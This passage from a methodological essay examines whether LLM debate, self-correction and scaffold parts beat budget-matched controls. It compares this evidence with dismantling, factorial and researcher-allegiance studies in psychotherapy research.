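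Many published comparisons don't control for any of this. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-read the results of nine studies of debate and similar multi-agent systems. The systems beat a single answer in 123 cases that also had a sampled control, but 53 of those wins disappeared against that control. Most of those 53 could have been due to chance even before that comparison. Six of the nine studies set out to test multi-agent systems sceptically, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often such systems work in general.

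The same review suggests that stricter matching doesn't always make debate look worse. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) equalised the number of tokens that models used for thinking. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the multi-agent systems were only 0.7 points behind on average.

### Debate against voting in 23 models

The most thorough budget-matched test of debate is *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, by Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026). They tested 23 open-weight models, from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, in more than 5,500 runs. In the standard debate, three copies of a model debated for three rounds. The control took a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. They tested every method on the same 100 questions per task. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

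| Task | Single answer | Debate | Nine-sample vote | Debate with very different personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Commonsense questions (CSQA) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Mean | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 | 81.9 |

Debate scored 4 points higher than a single answer, and voting gained slightly more. The difference between debate and voting was significant only on the commonsense questions, where voting scored 2.3 points higher. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the copies of the model repeatedly took one another's work as input. Debate also took 1.6 times as long.

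The exchange turned wrong answers into right ones in 7.6% of cases and right answers into wrong ones in 4.0%. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange of answers and then stayed flat. Debate therefore corrects some mistakes, but using the same number of calls to generate independent answers corrects at least as many.

On a fifth task, writing short biographies, 64.6% of checkable claims were correct with nine independent drafts and 55.6% with debate. That gap is harder to interpret because the independent-draft control pooled claims from nine biographies and the debate condition pooled claims from three.

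Some researchers argue that debate needs different models rather than copies of one. Ferreira and colleagues built 80 teams of three models each and compared every team's debate with a nine-sample vote among the same three models. Debate scored 1.04 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61), and 0.93 points lower in a repeat with new questions. But teams of only strong models did 0.44 points better with debate, and one arrangement of larger teams did 2.8 points better on the academic questions. Mixing models was useful even without debate. Some weak and middling teams beat their own best member by more than 10 points, and voting produced more of that gain than debate did.

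Adding personas to debate lowered accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual personas, including a pirate captain and a Zen master. For each model, they used its internal representations of the descriptions to rank all 19,600 possible trios from most alike to most different, then tested eleven trios from across that range. Most of the change came with three nearly identical personas, which lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on school mathematics, 4.2 on academic questions and 7.3 on commonsense questions, compared with debate without personas. More varied trios recovered part of the loss, for example 2.9 points on the academic questions. If diversity drove the gains from debate, accuracy should instead have started near the no-persona level and risen as the personas became more different.

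Ferreira and colleagues suggest that playing any role takes up capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. The smaller penalty in stronger models is consistent with this explanation. The extra text is an unlikely cause, since the descriptions were only 11 to 19 words long and their length explained less than 9% of the variation between personas. However, few of the roles were relevant to the questions, so the result is better evidence about irrelevant personas than about telling a model to be a mathematician before a mathematics test.

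The main limitation is that Ferreira and colleagues used small models. They did so partly because a frontier model would answer nearly all of these questions correctly, leaving little for debate to improve. It is still unknown whether the strongest current models benefit more from debate on much harder problems.

### Two budget errors that changed the result

In this study, debate initially scored clearly below voting, by 1.84 points, because five of the models ran out of room in their context windows. A context window is the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, including what it writes. These models wrote very long chains of reasoning, and by the last round the transcript had filled their windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. They then returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. When Ferreira and colleagues repeated the affected runs with a window of 131,000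 tokens, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

A different error favoured debate. On a set of very hard science questions, debate led voting by 3.2 points, although the lead wasn't statistically significant. The software didn't recognise eight reasoning models and limited their thinking to 4,096 tokens instead of 40,960. Many of the independent answers stopped mid-derivation. Debate was less affected because the models could build on one another's answers in later rounds and finish sooner. With the full 40,960 tokens, debate scored 54.3% and voting 54.9%.

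In each case, both conditions had the same nominal budget, and the researchers found the errors only when they checked the models' outputs. Any budget-matched comparison should therefore report how many answers were empty or cut off in each condition.

### The argument that debate is a fair gamble

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a mathematical reason why debate might add nothing to a vote. In their model, each copy holds a weight for each possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. The copy then reads every copy's answer, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

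For example, suppose each of five copies starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five will answer correctly. Adding the five answers to each copy's weights then gives 6 and 4, which is still 60%. If all five are right, the chance rises to 80% (8 to 2), and if only one is right, it falls to 40% (4 to 6). Averaged over all possible outcomes, it stays at 60%. This kind of process is called a martingale. If debate works this way, further rounds change individual copies' answers without making them more accurate on average, and the gain comes from the vote.

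The theorem depends on two assumptions. The first is that the copies a debater listens to are, on average, as likely to be right as the debater, which holds for identical copies that all read one another. The second is that debaters only count answers, so a sound argument has no more influence than a bad one. The second assumption is strong, because debate is supposed to help by letting good arguments persuade. Only experiments can show whether they do.

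Choi and colleagues ran those experiments with five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. The average accuracy of individual copies stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. With Qwen2.5 7B, a single answer averaged 72.1%, two rounds of debate 73.8% and a vote 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.3% and 72.4%. The vote used the answers the copies gave before the debate, so it took much less computation. But the vote's lead with Qwen came entirely from the arithmetic set, where it scored 99% and debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, debate was ahead by a fraction of a point on average.

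Ferreira and colleagues' counts don't fit a strict martingale either, since corrections outnumbered new errors by almost two to one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model allows for this. If a is the chance that a wrong copy becomes right in a round, and b the chance that a right copy becomes wrong, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × a − p × b

With a = 30% and b = 10%, copies that start at 60% accuracy gain 6 points in one round, while copies that start at 90% lose 6. The break-even point is 75%. This would explain why debate can help a weak model and harm a strong one even when a and b are the same for both. Where debate does improve accuracy, it still has to improve it more than independent votes would with the same budget.

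Choi and colleagues also tried to make debate favour correct answers. In one version, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous majority, and in another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on plain debate, by up to about 5 points on average, but the best version still averaged 76.3% with Qwen, just below the simple vote.

### Results in debate's favour

Huang and Caragea (2025) report in *MADIAVE* that debate beat a vote with the same number of calls. The task was to infer unstated product features, such as the shape of a piece of jewellery, from a photo and a title. Two copies of GPT-4o debated for five rounds, which takes ten calls, and the control was a vote over ten independent answers. Debate scored 87.91%, voting 86.69% and a single answer 85.68%. In defence of matching calls, Huang and Caragea argue that token use is hard to equalise and varies with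 the model and the length of the discussion, but they accept that debate usually requires the models to read more text.

The 1.2-point lead is probably too high. Elsewhere the paper gives 86.83% for the same two copies and five rounds, which would be a lead of only 0.14 points, or about two products out of 1,610. The 87.91% figure corresponds to choosing the best number of rounds for each product category after seeing the scores. A better argument for debate is that two copies and two rounds scored 87.42% with only four calls. This result still needs a test on new products, since two rounds was also the best of several settings.

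Other large gains have not yet been compared with a control that uses the same amount of computation. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), three copies of Llama 3 8B discussed long murder mysteries. Debates that ended in a vote averaged about 55%, compared with 29.5% for one chain-of-thought answer and 28% for debates that continued until the copies agreed. The rule for ending a debate clearly matters, so a poor result for one debate setup doesn't show that all of them are ineffective. But across tasks, the voting debates averaged 3.38 rounds and the consensus debates 1.42, so some of the difference may come from extra computation.

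The theoretical case for debate is stronger when the participants know different things. If every copy of a model reads the same question, no message can contain evidence that the others lack. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* argues from information theory that a message written from a text can't hold more information about the answer than the text itself, so an ideal reader of the full text would never do worse than a reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers and can benefit from more processing, so experiments are still necessary. The argument also doesn't apply when no single participant can see all the evidence.

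Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested that situation with a puzzle about choosing the best of four candidates. Each of five copies saw four shared facts that favoured a wrong candidate and two of the six facts that favoured the right one. Debate found the right candidate in 18.2% of cases, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used almost the same number of tokens. Voting failed because the shared facts led nearly every copy to the same wrong candidate. But debate still did worse than random guessing (25%) and slightly worse than a sham debate with irrelevant messages, and the copies rarely passed on all the facts they had been given. A single call with all the facts scored 92.5%, so putting the evidence in one prompt, where possible, is much better than debate.

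Matching the computing budget sometimes isn't possible, for instance when a judge cannot read or understand material that the debaters can. Ferreira and colleagues cite 2024 studies by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues as the clearest successes for debate, and both involved unequal information of this kind. A vote among copies that all lack the evidence is a weak control in such cases. It would be more informative to measure the judge's accuracy without the debate, and with the same material in some simpler form.

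### Self-correction and the known answer

Early claims for self-correction had a more basic problem than an unmatched budget. Several studies used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy on one reasoning benchmark rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with this help, but fell to 91.5% after one round of self-correction without it and to 89.0% after two. With the help, the score can't fall, because the program keeps every right answer and gives the model another try at every wrong one. Even random revisions would therefore tend to raise the score on two-option questions.

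Those figures are out of date, because GPT-4 is an old model and reasoning models now check and revise their work within a single answer. The lesson for experiments still applies, since a scaffold that retries until it passes a hidden test has the same advantage.

Later work has turned to whether separate rounds of self-correction justify the computation they use. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a model that rereads its draft uses tokens to do so in every round but gets no benefit from voting. In their tests, tight token limits could lower accuracy before any benefit appeared, and the gains were modest for the number of tokens used.

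*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports better results for self-correction than for debate. On difficult academic questions, Qwen scored 66.7% after three rounds of self-correction and 60.7% after three rounds of debate, which used almost three times as many tokens. Self-correction also beat debate with the other two models, Ministral and Llama. But self-correction used about 6,200 tokens with Qwen, compared with 253 for a single answer. Qwen also scored 66.7%, using only 619 tokens, when asked to work carefully, try several approaches and verify the result in one long answer. Ministral scored 70.0% with the long answer and 65.3% with self-correction. On a set of hard mathematics problems, however, self-correction beat the long answer by 17.5 points with Qwen and by almost 30 with Ministral. The long answer used far fewer tokens in every case, so a vote over several long answers would be the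 fairer control.

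## Taking the technique apart

When a technique beats a budget-matched control, researchers can then find out which part of it helps. A dismantling study compares the full technique with a version that lacks one part, and an additive study compares the technique with a version that has one extra part. For a coding scaffold with a planner and a critic, a dismantling study might run the scaffold with both and then with the planner alone.

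An additive study could use the same two conditions, with the planner-only version as the starting point. The designs differ in what the experimenter regards as the standard package and, often, in what they hope to find. *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?*, a 2013 review of such studies in psychotherapy by Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, notes that researchers usually add a part because they expect it to help, while those who remove one may want to show that it is unnecessary.

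### Cognitive therapy in three versions

One of the most influential dismantling studies tested the theory behind cognitive therapy for depression, which holds that patients recover because they change their negative thinking. Jacobson and Dobson (1996), in *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression*, worked with several colleagues and randomly assigned 150 outpatients to one of three versions. Each version contained the one before it:

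1. Behavioural activation, which gets patients to do more rewarding things.
2. Behavioural activation plus exercises for changing automatic negative thoughts.
3. The full therapy, which also works on core schemas, the deeper beliefs behind those thoughts.

The full therapy did no better than either shorter version, at the end of treatment or six months later. The same four experienced cognitive therapists delivered all three, and any bias would have favoured the full therapy. Behavioural activation alone also changed negative thinking as much as the full therapy did. This is a problem for the theory, because those patients had not practised changing their thoughts.

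However, the trial did not show that the versions work equally well. Bell and colleagues put the average difference between the full therapy and the shorter versions at d = −0.06, slightly in favour of the shorter ones, with a standard error of 0.20. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.45 to 0.33. With only 150 patients, the trial was too small to rule out that the missing parts were moderately useful or moderately harmful.

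A trial published in 2006 suggested that behavioural activation was better than cognitive therapy for severe depression. Lorenzo-Luaces and Dobson (2019), in *Is Behavioral Activation (BA) More Effective than Cognitive Therapy (CT)*, reanalysed the 1996 data with the same methods and found no such advantage. Ciharova, Furukawa and colleagues, in *Cognitive Restructuring, Behavioral Activation and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, combined 45 trials with 3,382 patients and found no evidence that behavioural activation, work on thoughts, and the two together differ in effectiveness. But only four groups of patients had received work on thoughts alone, so it is still unclear how effective that is by itself.

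### Sixty-six component studies

Ahn and Wampold (2001) pooled 27 comparisons from component studies published in the 1990s. The full packages did slightly worse than the partial ones, but the difference was not significant (d = −0.20). Ahn and Wampold concluded that specific ingredients were not responsible for the benefits of therapy. Bell and colleagues later gathered 66 studies with 3,244 participants and analysed the two designs separately. The table shows how much better the larger package did on the problem the therapy was meant to treat, with 95% confidence intervals.

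| Design | End of treatment | Follow-up, usually at about six months |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantling | d = 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12), 30 studies | d = 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22), 19 studies |
| Additive | d = 0.14 (0.03 to 0.24), 34 studies | d = 0.28 (0.15 to 0.41), 32 studies |

Adding a part to a treatment helped a little, but removing one made no detectable difference. The effect of adding a part was larger at follow-up because patients who had received it kept improving after treatment, while the others mostly stayed the same. Extra sessions don't seem to explain the benefit, because the effect at the end of treatment was the same with or without them.

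There are two reasons for caution about the additive result. First, Flückiger, Del Re and Wampold (2015) reanalysed the data with methods designed for repeated measurements and could not reproduce the growth at follow-up. Second, judging from the two standard errors, a gap between the designs as large as the one between 0.14 and 0.01 would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the studies could all be estimating the same small benefit.

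### The eye movements in EMDR

In eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), a treatment mainly for post-traumatic stress, the patient recalls a distressing memory while following the therapist's moving finger. Critics suspect that recalling the memory produces the benefit and that the eye movements add nothing. A dismantling study is ideal for testing this, because a therapist can leave out the eye movements and keep nearly everything else.

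Ten of the 30 dismantling studies in the review by Bell and colleagues did this. Their results ranged from d = 0.33 in favour of the eye movements to 0.63 against them, and three were exactly zero. The average, weighted by precision, is about −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.21. These studies make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a small one. *A meta-analysis of the contribution of eye movements in processing emotional memories* (Lee and Cuijpers, 2013) pooled a different set of treatment trials and found a moderate benefit, d = 0.41.

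The two reviews disagree partly because they include different trials, and the people who ran those trials often had a stake in the answer. Bell and colleagues think that many of the ten trials in their review were designed to debunk the eye movements. The choice of substitute also matters, and one of the ten trials included a version that used sound instead. If patients do equally well with a substitute, the eye movements may be useless, or any task that takes up some of the patient's attention may work. An experimenter who replaces a critic's comments with other text faces the same problem.

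### What a null result leaves open

A dismantling study that finds no difference can't show that common factors caused the improvement, because both groups still received a treatment with potentially active parts. In the 1996 trial, every patient received behavioural activation, which may itself be a specific ingredient. Testing common factors directly would have required a group that received only those.

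Parts can also depend on one another. Bell and colleagues point out that removing a part also removes anything it achieved jointly with the others, which can make the part look more important than it is on its own. If two parts do the same job, removing one can make it look less important than it is, because the other still does that job.

The order of the parts also affects how useful each one looks. Patients often improve most in the early weeks, so the parts that come first tend to look effective and the later ones unnecessary. A scaffold could produce the same pattern if its planner solved all the easy problems before they reached the critic.

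The biggest weakness of the therapy studies is their small size. Therapy beats a placebo by about d = 0.48, and one part of a therapy should contribute less than the whole, so Bell and colleagues took half of that, 0.24, as a plausible effect for one part. A study needs more than 250 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The studies they reviewed averaged 23 per group, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.84 but not much less. Most would have missed a useful ingredient.

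### Factorial designs

A factorial design switches several parts on and off in combination. Watkins and Newbold (2020), in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, explain it by redesigning the 1996 trial. Their design includes or omits each of three parts: behavioural activation, work on automatic thoughts and work on core schemas. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups, of which the original trial had three. The main effect of behavioural activation is the average result of the four groups with it minus the average of the four without it. The original trial could not estimate this because it had no group without behavioural activation.

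The design also shows whether parts interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether another is present. It controls for common factors better than most placebos do, because the groups with and without a given part have, on average, the same therapists, structure, rationale and mixture of other parts.

Factorial designs need fewer participants too, because each participant contributes to the estimate for every part. Watkins and Newbold describe IMPROVE-2, a factorial trial of seven parts of internet-delivered CBT, which needed 736 people. They calculate that a dismantling study, which removes the parts one after another, would have needed 2,576 people, and seven separate experiments would have needed 5,152.

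Testing every combination of seven parts would have required 128 conditions, so IMPROVE-2 used a fractional factorial design with 32. The researchers chose the 32 so that each part appeared in half of them and the parts did not tend to occur together. This design cannot fully separate the effect of a single part from certain interactions among three or more parts, but researchers usually assume that such interactions are negligible.

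### What two factorial therapy trials found

Sakata, Toyomoto and colleagues (2022), in *Components of smartphone cognitive-behavioural therapy for subthreshold depression among 1093 university students*, ran one of the largest factorial trials of therapy. Japanese students with mild depressive symptoms used a phone app with any combination of five parts:

- self-monitoring
- behavioural activation
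- cognitive restructuring, which teaches people to find alternatives to negative thoughts
- assertiveness training
- problem-solving

Symptoms fell in every group over eight weeks, by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. No part made a significant difference. The effects ranged from 0.04 in favour of behavioural activation to 0.06 against assertiveness training, and the researchers found no notable interactions between pairs of parts.

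This null result is much more informative than the one from 1996. The researchers designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.20, and the 95% confidence intervals for all five parts exclude a benefit that large. The app also taught some of the intended skills. Students who received cognitive restructuring or assertiveness training improved in those skills, but their depression did not improve more than other students' did.

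Sakata and colleagues suggest several reasons why the parts might still work elsewhere. The students had mild symptoms, and some may have signed up mainly for the payment. Everyone, including those assigned none of the five parts, received a lesson on stress and CBT, weekly symptom checks and encouraging emails, which may have left little for the five parts to add. Students assigned all five parts had a lot to do, and only 61% finished the fifth. More than half of the students joined during the pandemic, when they had few chances to practise being assertive or try new activities.

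*Long-Term Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy on Depression Prevention* (Nakagami, Uwatoko and colleagues, 2024) followed a wider group of 1,626 students from the same project for a year. None of the therapy's parts significantly changed the risk of a major depressive episode, but with only 133 episodes, the trial could not rule out worthwhile effects. For assertiveness training, the confidence interval runs from a 40% lower risk to a 20% higher one.

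*Investigation of active ingredients within internet cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression* (Watkins, Newbold and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from the IMPROVE-2 trial, which tested 767 adults with more serious depression. Average depression scores fell by 7.8 points on a 27-point scale during treatment. Six of the therapy's seven parts had no detectable effect. The seventh, absorption training, teaches people to immerse themselves in what they are doing. It lowered scores by an extra 0.54 points at the six-month follow-up, but not at the end of treatment.

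That one positive result is weak evidence. The trial tested seven parts at two time points and used a lenient threshold of p < 0.10, so one or two of the 14 tests would probably have come out positive by chance. Watkins and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement probably came from natural recovery, general factors such as patients' expectations, and features common to all the CBT parts, such as making plans. The trial had no untreated group, so they could not separate these explanations.

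The two trials make it unlikely that any one of these parts produces most of the benefit of therapy delivered through a screen. They provide less evidence about face-to-face therapy, where a therapist can choose parts that suit the patient and build each session on the last.

### A worked example: a critic and a second attempt

Scaffolds are well suited to factorial experiments because a researcher can run every combination on the same tasks. For example, two coding scaffolds can each have a critic, which is a second call to the model that reviews the first program, and a second attempt, in which the model revises its work. The critic only writes comments in scaffold A, but fixes mistakes itself in scaffold B. The numbers below are invented.

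| Critic | Second attempt | Scaffold A: tasks solved | Scaffold B: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 60% | 60% |
| On | Off | 60% | 70% |
| Off | On | 62% | 70% |
| On | On | 74% | 71% |

For scaffold A, the calculations are:

main effect of the critic = (60 + 74)/2 − (60 + 62)/2 = 6 pp

main effect of the second attempt = (62 + 74)/2 − (60 + 60)/2 = 8 pp

interaction = (74 − 62) − (60 − 60) = 12 pp

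The interaction is the critic's effect with a second attempt minus its effect without one. It is large because the critic's comments are useless unless the model can act on them in a second attempt.

Most AI papers instead use one-at-a-time ablation, which removes each part from the full scaffold in turn. In scaffold A, removing the critic lowers the score by 12 points and removing the second attempt lowers it by 14. These drops add up to 26 points, although the whole scaffold gains only 14 over the plain model. Someone who instead added each part to the plain model by itself would find a gain of 0 points from the critic and 2 from the second attempt, and might abandon both.

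For Scaffold B, ablation misleads in the opposite direction. Removing both parts lowers the score by 11 points, but removing either one alone lowers it by only 1, so an ablation that removes one part at a time suggests that neither matters. In the factorial design, each part has a main effect of 5.5 points and their interaction is −9, because the critic and the second attempt mostly fix the same mistakes.

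Main effects can also mislead. The critic's main effect of 6 points in scaffold A is the average of gains of 0 and 12, so no version of the scaffold gains 6 points from adding the critic. Researchers should report the score and cost of every combination.

The four versions also use different amounts of computation, so this design alone can't show that the content of the criticism helps. The researcher could add a third setting for the critic, a sham that returns equally long comments about a different program. If the sham plus a second attempt also solved 74% of tasks, the content of the comments would not matter.

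With five parts and 200 short tasks, testing every combination takes 6,400 runs, which is often practical. When each run takes hours, a fractional design reduces the number of runs, but it is riskier for scaffolds than for therapy. Parts of a scaffold often depend on each other by design, as when a critic is useful only with both a test runner's output and another attempt. A three-way interaction like that may be too large to ignore.

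### Dismantling chain-of-thought and ReAct

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced chain-of-thought in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and also tested why it worked. To see whether extra tokens alone improved accuracy, they had models write a row of dots instead of reasoning steps. Accuracy was about the same as with a plain prompt. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, so the benefit seemed to come from writing useful steps before the answer.

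*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2023) tested which features of the reasoning steps matter by making the logic in the prompt's worked examples invalid. Models still achieved more than 80% to 90% of the performance they had with correct examples. It mattered more that the steps were relevant to the question and in a sensible order. This result applies only to the logic in the examples. The models still wrote coherent reasoning of their own, so the examples may mainly have shown them what form an answer should take.

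Later work has complicated the finding about dots. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small models to use filler tokens to solve two artificial problems that they could not solve when answering immediately. The models learned this only with specially designed training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, found that some recent commercial models gain a little from filler without such training. Extra tokens alone therefore did not help the models of 2022, but they may help a little now.

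For models trained to produce reasoning, the content of the steps may matter less than it appears. Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models on planning problems paired with reasoning from other problems. These models did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning, and sometimes better on unfamiliar problems. It is unclear whether this holds for large reasoning models, which learn from far more varied material.

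ReAct is supposed to work because the model's written thoughts guide its actions. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, using a text-based simulation of household tasks. They moved the thoughts so that thoughts and actions no longer alternated, and separately changed the content of the thoughts. Neither change affected performance much. Performance depended much more on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the new task.

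That test is now mostly of historical interest, because current agents usually learn to use tools during training and don't need examples to imitate. But the finding about examples still matters for reading older comparisons. If the examples written for ReAct were closer to the test tasks than those written for the baseline, ReAct would have shown a gain that had little to do with alternating thoughts and actions.

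### Debate without the arguments

The comparison of debate with self-correction in *The Cost of Consensus*, by Bertalanič and Fortuna, was part of a dismantling study of debate. Ten copies of a small model answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. The conditions differed in what the copies saw when they revised:

- Debate: each copy saw its own previous answer and the answers, confidence ratings and shortened reasoning of the other nine.
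- Unrelated messages: the reasoning each copy received was about different problems.
- Self-correction: each copy saw only its own previous answer.

All three conditions therefore had the same number of copies, rounds and votes, but only debate included relevant arguments from others. The mathematics problems were school questions containing unusually large numbers, and the academic questions covered university subjects such as physics and formal logic. The researchers ran every test three times, using 1,017 mathematics problems for Qwen and 100 questions in every other case.

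| Questions and model | Single answer | Debate | Unrelated messages | Self-correction | Tokens per question: debate | Tokens per question: self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Mathematics, Ministral | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Mathematics, Llama | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
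| Academic, Qwen | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Academic, Ministral | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Academic, Llama | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six rows and below unrelated messages in five, while using two to three times as many tokens as self-correction. Unrelated messages used between 13,400 and 21,700 tokens. That estimate is rough because the number of tokens written exactly matches the number for self-correction in every row, which would not happen if the two were run separately.

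The first row is the best evidence because it covers ten times as many problems as the others. Debate more than doubled the score of a single answer, but reading messages about unrelated problems scored 4.4 points higher than debate, and the order was the same in all three runs. The unrelated messages contained sensible reasoning, which might have shown the copies a useful method or layout. Even so, relevant arguments should have helped more if debate works as its inventors propose.

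Qwen's gain in mathematics seems to come from revising. In the first round, at least one of the ten copies had the right answer on only 39.7% of problems, so no vote over those answers could have scored higher. After two rounds of self-correction, the vote scored 61.0%. However, the first prompt limited answers to four lines and the revision prompt did not, so part of the gain may come from letting the model write more.

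The comparison also helps explain Ministral's collapse in mathematics. Adding unrelated messages lowered its score by 17 points compared with self-correction, and replacing them with real arguments lowered it by another 10.6. Much of the drop therefore came from having any other text in the prompt, although relevant messages made it worse. In debate, copies that had the right answer gave it up 70% of the time. In 56 of the 100 cases where self-correction succeeded and debate failed, most of the copies had been right before the debate began.

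Bertalanič and Fortuna blame much of debate's poor performance on conformity. Copies did agree more after debate, but the reported conformity rates of up to 85.5% are weaker evidence that copies gave in to one another than they appear. In at least some of the tests, the measure counts every copy whose answer matches the earlier majority, including copies that had held that answer all along. The researchers also criticise debate because correct answers were outvoted, but on the academic questions this happened more often with self-correction. With Qwen, at least one copy was right but lost the vote on 21.0% of those questions after self-correction and 13.7% after debate.

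The smaller comparisons are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. For Llama in mathematics, self-correction was right in 20 cases where debate was wrong, and wrong in 15 where debate was right. That gives a p-value of about 0.5, but the paper reports 0.155. With Qwen, debate trailed on the academic questions largely because it scored 54% in one run, compared with 63% and 65% in the other two. When the researchers made the model's answers more random, debate scored 61.7% on those questions and self-correction 60.0%. Showing each copy only two others' answers cut the cost of debate by more than half but didn't raise its accuracy above self-correction's.

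Debate did better in two of the additional tests. A team of five Llama and five Ministral copies scored 62.0% in mathematics with debate and 50.0% with self-correction. The same team did worse with debate on the academic questions, and a team of Qwen and Llama did slightly worse with it on both sets. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 90.0% on the academic questions with debate, 87.0% with self-correction and 86.0% with a plain vote over ten answers. In mathematics it scored 72.0%, 73.6% and 73.0%, in the same order. Its 3-point lead with debate on the academic questions is only three questions out of 100, so a larger test is needed to show whether reasoning models benefit from debate more than the older models did.

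## Allowing for who ran the study

Many of the people who ran the EMDR trials had a stake in the answer, which is common in psychotherapy research. Researcher allegiance is largely a matter of belief, which nobody can observe directly, so reviewers look for signs of it in the published article. Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou (2015), in *Disclosure of researcher allegiance in meta-analyses and randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy*, used this scale:

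| Score | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| 5 | An author developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists |
| 4 | An author developed the therapy but did not train or supervise anyone |
| 3 | An author advocates the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists |
| 2 | An author advocates the therapy without training anyone, or gave it better-trained therapists |
| 1 | The article explains this therapy more fully than its rival |
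| 0 | No apparent preference |

Reviewers should assign the score without looking at the results. The lower scores are still unreliable, because an author may write a more enthusiastic introduction after a trial goes well.

Authors seldom mention their allegiance. Of the 1,198 trials that Dragioti and colleagues examined, 793 (about two-thirds) had an author with some allegiance, but only 25 of those mentioned it and only one controlled for it. The two-thirds figure may be high, because they chose meta-analyses that contained at least one trial with an allegiant author. Of the 146 meta-analyses, 25 mentioned allegiance and six tried to measure its effect. Researchers may also have money at stake. *Improving the methodological quality of randomized clinical trials assessing psychotherapy* lists income from training courses, books, manuals and speaking fees.

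### Bias or good judgement?

*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) gives the broadest estimate, combining 30 meta-analyses. The correlation between allegiance and results was r = .262, equivalent to about d = 0.54, or 7% of the variation in results. That is far less than the 69% that Luborsky and colleagues reported in 1999, according to Winter's editorial *allegiance revisited* (2010). The correlation held across treatments and patients, but its size depended on whether the meta-analysts themselves favoured the idea of allegiance bias, so people who study this bias may also be subject to it.

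Researchers may back a therapy because it works, so the correlation doesn't prove bias. If that is the reason, correcting for allegiance would remove a real difference between treatments. *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy, which seem to be equally effective. If researchers only back the therapies that work better, allegiance should not predict the results of these comparisons, but it explained 12% of the variation in them. This is good evidence of bias, though the comparisons came from only 20 studies, and the versions may differ slightly in ways that experts can recognise.

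A second meta-analysis, *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), suggests how the bias works. In 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress, the link between allegiance and results was stronger in studies with weaker methods. Differences in how well-founded the two treatments were also explained part of the link. Researchers seem to have tested the treatment they favoured against a poorer version of its rival, which is the same problem as a weak baseline in AI.

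Developers may also get better results because they deliver their own therapy well. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) compared trials with and without an allied author. The odds ratio in favour of therapy was 1.31 times as large in trials with an allied author (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66), and 2.39 times as large if that author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. Among trials that checked whether therapists delivered the treatment as intended, the odds ratio was 0.99 times as large with an allied author as without, compared with 1.54 times among trials that didn't check. Dragioti and colleagues interpret this as bias, but checking the delivery would also remove a real advantage in skill. The distinction hardly matters to a clinic without the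 developer on its staff, because the clinic would not get the extra benefit in either case.

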